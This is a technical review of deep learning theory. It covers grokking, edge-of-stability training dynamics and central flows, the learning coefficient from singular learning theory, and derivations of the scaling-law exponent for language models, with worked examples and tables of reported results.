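The critical-norm account is wrong about a threshold, but its weaker claim that a large norm slows generalisation in networks without normalisation still stands. Grokking can also happen in other ways. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha, who observed it without weight decay while the norm was rising, and Notsawo and colleagues, who produced it by favouring sparse or low-rank weights.

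The evidence is weaker for flatness as a sole cause. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) used SAM on tasks where grokking is known to occur. SAM alone led to the flattest solutions, but they did not generalise. Adding SAM to weight decay made grokking much faster than it was with weight decay alone. Seeking flatness can therefore speed up a transition that something else causes. The two-weight network shows that SAM also changes the balance between layers, so the speed-up may not come from flatness itself.

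Some older explanations are too narrow. One is that sudden spikes in the training loss cause grokking, but most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without any spikes. Another is that a network generalises once it has enough data to determine the right internal representation, but this does not explain why some runs settle at middling accuracy.

Circuit efficiency has the best record, because it predicted ungrokking and explains why the amount of data matters. It is also compatible with the fixed-norm experiment, because a network whose total norm cannot change can still raise the scores of the right answers by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the more efficient one. At a high norm, those scores are already large and the training loss is close to zero, so the network has little to gain from the shift, which might explain the delay. This is a conjecture, because Truong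 and colleagues did not manipulate the circuits.

It is also uncertain how far the account extends beyond such tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that it needs two groups of circuits, one fast and inefficient and the other slow and efficient, with nothing in between. They expect a language model to contain many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so generalisation may not begin at a single moment.

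## Curvature and the learning coefficient: calculated values against measured ones

Experiments have not settled how sharpness affects generalisation, but theorists can predict sharpness itself well. If a network trains by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, they can usually calculate from the learning rate alone where its sharpness will level off. Simon and colleagues count this among the field's simple empirical laws. A theorem directly links a second calculated quantity, the learning coefficient, to test loss, but it concerns a different kind of learning from the one that produces neural networks.

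### The stability limit

Suppose the training loss depends on a single weight and equals ½Sx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1 and the error shrinks. Above 2/η the factor is less than −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. For η = 0.02 the limit is 100. At S = 95 the factor is −0.9, and ten steps reduce the error to about a third. At S = 105 it is −1.1, and ten steps multiply the error by 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

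A quadratic loss with many weights splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature. The most sharply curved direction becomes unstable first, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness. Real training losses are not quadratic, and standard convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, which guarantees that each step lowers the loss.

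### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training without reaching the limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

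With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 well before the end of training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the training loss jumped. On a quadratic the weights would have diverged, but here training entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many brief rises.

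The same thing happened in eleven architectures trained on those images with two different losses, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in a ResNet and two VGG networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also changed the learning rate during a run. They let a network settle at a sharpness of 200 with η = 2/200, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Since nothing else had changed, the learning rate must determine where the sharpness stops rising.

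Training would be very slow if it avoided the edge altogether. In one VGG network, the sharpness would have climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228 if nothing had stopped it. Staying below the limit would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps that training took with η = 0.16.

With cross-entropy loss, though, sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss flattens as the network becomes confident. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinite-width limit where the kernel stays constant. The 2/η calculation explains only where sharpness stops rising, and nobody has a general explanation of why it rises.

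### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee found the missing mechanism in 2023 by including the third derivatives of the loss. A valley with two weights shows how it works. Let x be the position across the valley and y the curvature of its walls, with the loss

L = ½yx² − αy.

The second term makes the loss fall as y grows, so gradient descent also steepens the walls, which is progressive sharpening. Each step changes x to (1 − ηy)x and adds η(α − ½x²) to y. With η = 0.02 and α = 0.5, y rises by about 0.01 per step while x is close to zero. Once y passes 100, x starts to swing with growing size, and when x² exceeds 1, y begins to fall. After y drops back below 100, the swings shrink, y starts rising again, and the cycle repeats.

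In a real network, let w be the average position, u the steepest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign from step to step and cancels out. The last term keeps the same sign because x² is never negative, so every swing also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness.

### Central flows

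Following each swing exactly is hard, and with several unstable directions the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore calculated the average path. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights obey

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

To find σ², they require the sharpness to stay at 2/η once it gets there. Only one value achieves this,

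σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖².

In the valley, this gives σ² = 2 × 0.5/1 = 1. Putting σ² back into the first equation removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When several eigenvalues have reached the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². When none has, σ² is zero and the equation describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The central flow has no constants to fit, but it assumes that sharpness levels off at 2/η, so its sharpness staying there is not evidence for it. It predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the training loss. For instance, it predicts that the average loss during training will exceed the loss at the averaged weights by σ²/η, which is 0.02 if η is 0.02 and σ² is 0.0004.

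Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested these predictions on six architectures, including a vision transformer and a Mamba sequence model, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a sorting task. The distance between the actual weights and the central flow generally stayed small, while the distance to gradient flow kept growing. In the vision transformer, three eigenvalues reached the limit, and the central flow correctly predicted the variance of the swings in all three directions. The central flow was less accurate with large learning rates, with ReLU units, after large spikes in the loss and, more often than not, with cross-entropy. The networks were small because calculating the flow takes far more computation than training.

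*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) measured the errors of several such models on networks with 31,000 to 157,000 weights. Each calculation started from the actual weights shortly before the sharpness reached the limit and ran for 1,500 to 3,000 steps after that. All the models stayed more than ten times closer to the averaged weights than gradient flow did. In a longer run, the error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and doubled when a third did, but was still less than a tenth of gradient flow's.

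Several different sets of equations therefore fit the same training runs. Regis and Chewi's rod flow, which follows the size of the swings as they grow and shrink, was three to four times more accurate than the next best model on two of the three networks, and slightly less accurate than the central flow on the third. Marion's *Edge Flow* (2026) also matches gradient descent closely. Once several eigenvalues have reached the limit, the sharpness settles somewhat above 2/η, which Edge Flow partly reproduces and the central flow rules out.

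The rival models are compatible in this case. For one unstable direction, the rod flow reduces to equations like the predator-prey equations, in which the size of the swings and the excess sharpness rise and fall in turn. The squared swing, averaged over a cycle, equals the central flow's σ². Regis and Chewi confirmed the relation for two unstable directions by averaging the rod flow over 250 steps. The resulting covariance matrix was nearly the same as the central flow's.

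Proofs cover much less than these experiments. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved that gradient descent stays close to a path constrained to sharpness 2/η, but only for a limited number of steps and only if the second-largest eigenvalue stays clearly below the limit. In practice several eigenvalues often reach it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed a simple function they had constructed and showed why its sharpness ends just below 2/η.

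### Small batches and adaptive optimisers

Most practitioners train with small batches and an optimiser such as Adam. With small batches, the sharpness tends to settle below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches, though sometimes it doesn't settle at all. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that batch sharpness reaches 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The paper proves that SGD becomes unstable when batch sharpness is more than slightly above 2/η, even if the ordinary sharpness is below 2/η.

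Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness is lower. Random differences between batches keep pushing the weights across the valley, so the swings never die down completely. They therefore reduce the sharpness even when it is below 2/η. The predicted gap is

2/η − sharpness ≈ ηβs²/(4α),

where s² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction, α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β measures how strongly the swings reduce sharpness. In the valley above, β is 1. A noise variance of 200 then gives a gap of 2 and a sharpness of 98. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance, which lowers the sharpness to 96.

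Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with the gaps they measured in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10. The formula is a weaker prediction than 2/η because α, β and s² all have to be measured on the network being tested. Its derivation assumes a single unstable direction and treats the swings and the sharpness as statistically independent.

Adaptive optimisers change the step size during training. RMSProp divides each weight's step by √ν, where ν is a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Swings in the weights make the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps, so training can become stable again without any fall in the ordinary sharpness. Sharpness does level off when it is measured after rescaling each weight to allow for its own step size. Adam adds momentum, so each step also includes part of the earlier ones, and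 this changes the limit on the rescaled sharpness.

| Training method | What levels off | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η |
| Gradient descent with Polyak momentum of 0.9 | Sharpness | 3.8/η |
| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 | Sharpness | 1.36/η |
| SGD with small batches | Batch sharpness | 2/η |
| RMSProp | Rescaled sharpness | 2/η |
| Adam with momentum of 0.9 | Rescaled sharpness | 38/η |

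Adam's level is ten times that of Polyak momentum because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 before adding it to the average. In Regis and Chewi's three networks, the measured value under Adam stayed within a few per cent of 38/η.

The central flow for RMSProp also revealed an effect that is hard to see from the algorithm alone. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the step size settles on average at 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever the learning rate η is. The learning rate then affects only how strongly the swings reduce curvature. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed this reduction from the equations and ran them again, the simulated weights moved into regions of higher curvature, where the steps had to be smaller, and in the long run the training loss fell more slowly.

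### What this match says about generalisation

All these results concern optimisation. The central flow contains the training loss and its derivatives, and its derivation doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random. If two networks train with η = 0.02, one on true labels and the other on random ones, and both reach the edge of stability, both will have a sharpness of about 100. The one trained on random labels will still classify new images no better than chance. In full-batch training at a fixed learning rate, the learning rate determines the sharpness of networks at the edge, so their sharpness is almost no guide to how well they generalise.

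One can calculate a network's test loss from the weights that the central flow predicts. Cohen, Damian and colleagues used predicted weights to calculate a network's outputs on a test example, and these were close to the actual outputs. But predicting the weights requires simulating the whole training run on the actual data, and the result doesn't explain a low test loss any better than the training run does.

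A higher learning rate lowers the limit on sharpness, so it would indirectly improve generalisation if flatter networks generalised better. The effect of learning rate on this limit is well supported for full-batch training, but the link between flatness and test loss is disputed. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues don't address the subject because the best test results usually require small batches, which their theory doesn't cover.

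### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, includes results about test loss. Instead of curvature, it uses V(ε), the volume of weights near the best ones whose expected loss on fresh data is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, the power of ε. An ordinary model with d weights, whose loss curves upwards in every direction, has λ = d/2. For the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, so the weights that minimise the loss form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4√ε·(1 + ½ln(1/ε)). The power of ε is ½, so λ is ½, and the logarithm is a smaller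 correction.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |

In Watanabe's theory, a model is singular if some changes to its weights leave its predictions the same, as in the second loss. Neural networks allow many such changes. One can also read λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

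Because the best weights overall usually can't be found, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count only the weights near a particular solution. They prove that this local λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness does not apply to it. In the network whose output is w₂w₁ with target 1, the good weights near any solution form a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is fifty times as sharp.

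### From volume to test loss

The theorem about test loss applies to Bayesian learning, which doesn't choose a single set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution over weights, raises the probability of those that fit the data, and averages all their predictions. Its expected excess test loss, compared with the best the model could do, is

λ/n + smaller terms,

where n is the number of training examples and the loss is −ln p.

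This follows from the volume V(ε). After n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have almost no probability left. The remaining weights make up a share of about n^(−λ) of the prior. If the learner predicts the examples one at a time, its total excess loss over n examples is minus the logarithm of this share, or about λ ln n. The next example adds λ(ln(n + 1) − ln n), which is about λ/n.

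A proof also requires independent examples, weights confined to a bounded region, and a prior that gives positive probability to the area around the best weights. The loss must be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and its variance must be small wherever its average is close to the minimum. The result is asymptotic, so it does not establish how large n must be before the smaller terms stop mattering.

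Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for linear networks of any depth and begins to extend it to ReLU units. When some layer is only as wide as the rank r of the true linear map, λ is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of that rank, or (r(inputs + outputs) − r²)/2. If every layer is wider than r, the formula has further terms. The table gives λ for a true map of rank 10 with 100 units in every layer and no constants, and the excess loss the theorem predicts for a million examples.

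| Network | Weights | Half the number of weights | λ | λ/n for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weight matrices | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 | 0.0040 |
| Three weight matrices | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,650 | 0.0037 |

The deeper network has 50% more weights but a lower λ, so ranking the two networks by number of weights gives the opposite order to ranking them by λ. For a Bayesian learner, additional weights can therefore reduce the expected test loss, even though both networks can represent the same functions.

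For nonlinear networks, theorists mostly have upper bounds on the learning coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives one for networks with a single hidden layer, partly because an earlier bound was far from the known value in some cases.

### Testing the estimator

For large networks λ has to be estimated. Lau and colleagues do this by moving the weights randomly around a solution w* and measuring how much the training loss rises on average:

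estimated λ = (n/ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*).

If n is 50,000 and the average rise is 0.01, the estimate is about 46. Each step of the random movement combines a gradient from a small batch, some noise and a pull back towards w*. A sampler of this kind would be guaranteed to visit weights with the right probabilities if it used full-batch gradients and a correction step, but small batches remove that guarantee, so the estimator needs an experimental check.

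In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) estimated the learning coefficient λ for many random linear networks with up to 100 million weights. The estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's exact values across several orders of magnitude. Lau and colleagues found that the agreement also held at solutions reached by SGD, where the same training data must be used both to find the solution and to estimate λ. No exact value is available for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, but small-batch and full-batch samplers gave almost the same estimates for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

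Furman and Lau point out a gap in the comparison with Aoyagi's values. Her formula gives the global λ, which is the smallest local λ among the best solutions, while they estimated the local λ at one solution chosen at random. They expected the two to be close but could not prove it. Mistakes are also easiest to find in linear networks, where a badly tuned sampler gives a visibly wrong number. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable in its experiments, but most networks have no exact value to tune it against.

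### Does the theorem describe trained networks?

It is easy to run together three separate claims about λ:

- *The estimator is accurate.* Experiments support this for linear networks, and more weakly for small ReLU networks.
- *The theorem is true.* Watanabe proved that Bayesian learning has an excess test loss of about λ/n under the stated assumptions, and no measurement on a trained network could add to the proof or refute it.
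- *Networks trained by gradient descent behave as the theorem describes.* Neither the proof nor the match with Aoyagi's values shows this. The estimator could be perfect and the theorem true even if λ/n were far from the test loss of every network trained by SGD.

Two ResNet18 runs by Liu and colleagues show why the third claim doesn't follow from the others. The runs differed only in their starting weights but ended almost 29 points apart in test accuracy. A Bayesian learner has no starting point, and both runs have the same global λ, so the theorem gives the same prediction for both. The local λ might differ between the two solutions, but the theorem doesn't cover a learner that stays near whichever solution it reaches.

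The most direct evidence in favour comes from Lau and colleagues' experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss was almost zero. Lau and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which avoids the pooling problem in some earlier comparisons. Stronger L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also went with a lower λ. But each setting could have affected λ and accuracy separately, so the results do not show that a lower λ causes better generalisation.

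Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the use of λ more than it has tested the link with test loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the local coefficient to grokking. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Chen and colleagues to treat the neighbourhood of each point on a training path as its own small Bayesian model. It also cites validation work by Hitchcock and Hoogland and six other studies from those two years that found the approach useful for understanding networks trained by stochastic methods. Such a study can detect a change inside a network without showing that the network's test loss is close to λ/n.

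*Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD. It adds that the two are closer than they look, since Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. This makes the third claim more plausible, but the approximation may lose the averaging over all good weights, which the theorem depends on. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), earlier work had established the relation between the local coefficient and generalisation only by experiment.

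A stricter test would use the size of the estimate as well as its direction. One could train networks on increasing amounts of data, estimate λ for each, and check whether the excess test loss equals λ/n with no fitted constant. This was not possible in the ResNet18 experiments, because the true λ of that network is unknown and Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between estimates. Their plots would look the same if the excess loss were ten times λ/n in every run.

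## Predicting how fast language models improve with data

For a fixed model, Watanabe's theorem implies that excess test loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/n. Language models improve much more slowly. Their test loss falls as a small power of the amount of training text. Companies use this relationship, called a scaling law, to plan large training runs. Until recently, researchers could find the power only by fitting it to finished runs. In 2026 one group calculated it from measurements of the text, and others proposed quite different reasons for its value.

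### What a fit leaves open

The usual scaling law for data is

L(P) = E + B·P^(−α),

where P is the number of training tokens and α is the scaling exponent. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data there is, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess loss is L − E. With α = 0.3, ten times more data leaves about half of it.

A handful of training runs is enough to fit E, B and α, but the three constants are hard to separate. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported a data exponent of 0.095, using a formula without E. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included E and got 0.28 for the runs behind their Chinchilla model. A later refit of those runs gave 0.37. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out E can easily cut an exponent to less than half its value, and that the fitted constants depend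 on the range of runs included.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of E. Suppose E is 1.5, the excess loss is 3 at a million tokens, and α is 1/3. The total loss is 4.50 at one million tokens, 2.89 at ten million and 2.15 at a hundred million. Someone who assumed E was zero would calculate an exponent of 0.19 from the first tenfold increase and 0.13 from the second.

A good fit also doesn't explain why the exponent is 0.3 rather than 0.1 or 1, or indicate whether it is about to change. Deriving the exponent requires finding a measurable property of text and showing how it limits learning. The kernel formula does this for fixed features, but language models learn their features. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

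### From word statistics to an exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two statistics. One is the uncertainty about the next token. Almost anything can follow "a", but after "once upon a" the next word is nearly always "time". Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the last n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, which plays the part of E, and the difference shrinks roughly as

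H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other statistic is how strongly tokens a given distance apart are correlated. Suppose "dog" makes up 1 per cent of a text and "barked" 0.1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, we would find "dog" followed exactly five tokens later by "barked" at 0.001 per cent of positions. If we find the pair at 0.003 per cent, the covariance is the difference, 0.002 per cent. Cagnetta and colleagues put the covariances of all pairs at distance n into a table and use its largest singular value as the strength of the correlation. This strength falls roughly as n^(−β).

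A model sees only a sample of the language, and counting pairs in P tokens adds random noise of about 1/√P to the table. A correlation of strength n^(−β) stands out from this noise only up to a distance of about

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

Tokens further back than n* are no use to the model yet, because the sample does not reveal how they relate to the next token. If the model makes nearly full use of the tokens within n*, its loss is about H_n*, so

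excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For one of the datasets, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Doubling the usable context therefore requires detecting correlations 54 per cent as strong, which takes 3.4 times as many tokens. The doubling reduces the excess loss by 20 per cent.

The main assumption, which Cagnetta and colleagues call fast learning, is that the model makes nearly full use of its usable context. If the errors within that context shrink only as P^(−δ), the loss falls with the smaller of the exponents δ and γ/(2β). They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count short word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly for these methods. The text therefore determines the exponent only for architectures that learn fast enough.

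This is a scaling argument, not a proof. The two power laws are empirical, and nobody has shown that a network must detect correlations between pairs of tokens before it can use them. Cagnetta and colleagues mention artificial hierarchical data on which convolutional networks do better than the argument allows, because they apply what they learn at one position to all the others.

### Predictions and measurements

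Cagnetta and colleagues ran experiments on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained a separate transformer from scratch for each dataset size. They tuned the training settings, made at least eight passes over the data, and checked whether larger networks did better, so that the amount of text would limit performance.

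| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from next-token uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Predicted excess loss left after ten times more data | 65% | 72% |
| Measured exponent, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured exponent, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
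| Measured exponent, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | no data |

The measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals, but the errors on the predictions are single standard errors. At 95 per cent, the predictions run from about 0.16 to 0.21 for TinyStories and from 0.09 to 0.19 for WikiText, so the WikiText prediction would have agreed with quite different results. More impressively, the two datasets have clearly different measured exponents, and the dataset with the larger predicted exponent also has the larger measured one.

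A harder test uses the losses at separate context lengths. Let L_n be a model's loss on tokens that it predicts from exactly n preceding ones. As the training set grows, L_n should fall until the usable context reaches n, then level off at a dataset size proportional to n^(2β) and a loss proportional to n^(−γ). On TinyStories, the curve for 16 tokens should therefore level off at 11.5 times as much data as the curve for 4 tokens, and at 64 per cent of the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled all the curves by these factors, and on both datasets they fell almost onto a single line. The same two exponents had to align all the curves, and the researchers did not fit either one to make this happen. This alignment, which physicists call a collapse, is probably the best evidence for the theory, although the researchers judged it by eye. On TinyStories it became visibly worse when they moved β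 outside its error range or γ outside 0.31 to 0.34.

They also tested the fast-learning assumption on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They measured how fast L_n approached its final value, using only datasets at least ten times the size at which the correlations become detectable. At every n, L_n approached its final value faster than P^(−0.185), as the assumption requires. This is weaker evidence than the collapse, because they chose each final value to give the straightest line.

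### Weak points and replies

A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion contexts of only three tokens, so nobody can find H_n by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used L_n from the model trained on the most text. So one of the two supposed statistics of language comes from the same kind of network whose learning they want to predict. They reply that other architectures give the same curve, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and Infini-gram, which looks up word sequences. This is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. The calculation still needs a model trained on the largest dataset, so it explains the learning curve up to that size rather than forecasting it.

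For WikiText, the statistics cover a very short range. The researchers estimated γ from the first three context lengths and its error from the first four. They estimated β from six distances between 1 and 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations fall at a different rate. They answer that the usable context stays below 32 tokens for the amounts of text they had, which justifies the choice for these experiments. But with more text, the exponent should change.

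The LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories is an exception to the collapse. Its curves line up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25. Cagnetta and colleagues note that this model's overall loss still falls at a rate compatible with an exponent of 0.185, and they leave the discrepancy to later work. β is a property of the stories, which were the same for every model, so this model evidently did not become able to use each context length at the dataset size the theory predicts.

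The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens in these experiments. Nakaishi (2026), in Japanese seminar slides on *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, puts it at about ten tokens. Current models accept 100,000 or more. If the TinyStories exponents held throughout, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their account applies at the scale of industrial training. Nakaishi adds that it remains unexplained why transformers learn so quickly once a correlation is visible and why the statistics of language follow power laws at all, although both facts are central to the argument.

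Another difficulty is that the theory concerns the excess loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to the total loss, which includes the irreducible loss, and to have estimated γ in the same way. The TinyStories exponent drifts downwards as they include more points. They expect this once the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts, but an irreducible loss above zero would have the same effect, as in the invented curve. The mechanism can still hold, because if the loss equals H_n*, the slope of the total loss is the slope of the total uncertainty divided by 2β, whatever the value of H_∞. But 0.185 would then describe the total loss over a limited range, and the exponent of the excess loss could be considerably higher.

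### Dimension, skills and rare features

Most earlier explanations also trace the exponent to the data. One family of theories, which includes work by Sharma and Kaplan, treats the examples as points on a surface with d dimensions. A network has to fill the gaps between the points, which shrink slowly with more data if d is large. A hundred points are about 0.1 apart in a unit square but about 0.63 apart in a ten-dimensional unit cube. The exponent is therefore inversely proportional to d. Barkeshli and colleagues object that a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious surface of this kind.

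Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many discrete skills, starting with the most frequently needed. Suppose the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−z), with z above 1, and that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn. A model trained on P tokens then learns roughly P^(1/z) skills. The skills it has not learned matter for a share of tokens proportional to P^(−(1 − 1/z)), so the exponent is 1 − 1/z, which is 1/3 for z = 1.5 and 0.19 for z = 1.23.

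Skills are hard to count without looking at the learning curve, so z is close to being a free parameter. Word frequencies are easy to count, but they give too low a value. The formula needs a number above 1, and Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured about 0.94 for both WikiText-2 and the web collection OpenWebText. They solve a model that predicts each word from the previous one through a narrow random layer. Its loss depends on word frequencies and the layer's width, and their formulas closely match experiments on both collections. They also warn that too little data, too small a model and too little training can all produce similar learning curves.

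Other work connects or extends these ideas:

- Brill (2024), in *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, derives both the skill picture and the surface picture from one model of how data points form clusters. Which picture applies depends on the clusters.
- Dębowski (2026), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, looks for a deductive route from word frequencies to the scaling law. It passes through a hypothesis about uncertainty closely related to the power law for H_n. Cagnetta and colleagues consider an earlier version highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependence.
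- Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, study features so rare that some never occur in the training data. If the jth feature appears in a share j^(−2) of examples, 10,000 examples contain roughly the first hundred. More data then reveals new features slowly, and the exponent for data is half the exponent for model size.

Superposition is an explanation only of how loss depends on a model's width when data are plentiful, so it does not conflict with γ/(2β). A network with a few thousand units per layer has to represent far more features than that, so it assigns them overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and when the network represented all its features,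 its loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it kept only the most common features, the exponent depended on their frequencies, as in the skill theory. Four families of public language models matched the 1/m rule.

### Scaling laws from data without power laws

All the theories that start from the data assume that the data contain a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this assumption is necessary. They generated a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links, produced walks by repeatedly stepping from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The points have similar numbers of neighbours, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially, so these data contain no power law.

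The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The best exponential curve had a mean squared error 24 times larger than the power law's. The transformers learned more slowly than a simple program that counts how often each step occurs, which would have an exponent of 1. On a smaller network of about 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the exponent was 0.68.

This refutes the general claim that scaling laws must inherit their form from the data, but not the account based on usable context. In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next one, so H_n stops falling at n = 1 and a longer context adds nothing. All the improvement comes from better use of context that is already usable, which Cagnetta and colleagues describe with δ. An exponent of 0.75 is far above 0.185, as fast learning would require.

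Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language. For sequences generated from the word-pair frequencies of web text, the exponent was 0.55. For text written by a one-layer or two-layer transformer, it was about 0.46. For real web text, it was 0.51, 0.41 or 0.36, depending on the number of layers, the context length and how they scaled the network's weights and learning rates. These differences are uncertain because the exponent also varied between networks of different sizes within each setting, but they are some evidence against any theory in which the text alone determines the exponent, or in which the exponent never changes.

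### A universal exponent of one third

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the exponent comes from the last step of a language model. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function makes the token's probability proportional to e^score. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model must score it much higher than every other token.

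Suppose the scores already have the right pattern and training only has to increase their overall size b. If one token is nearly certain in most contexts, the loss comes mainly from contexts in which the two highest scores almost tie. The share of such contexts shrinks as 1/b, so the loss is proportional to 1/b and its slope to 1/b². Gradient descent moves b at a rate proportional to the slope,

db/dt ∝ 1/b².

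It follows that b³ grows in proportion to t, so b grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). This holds while b is large but still well below the size that would match the true probabilities. The time t is the sum of the learning rates used so far. If the model sees each token only once, at a constant learning rate and batch size, t is proportional to P, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

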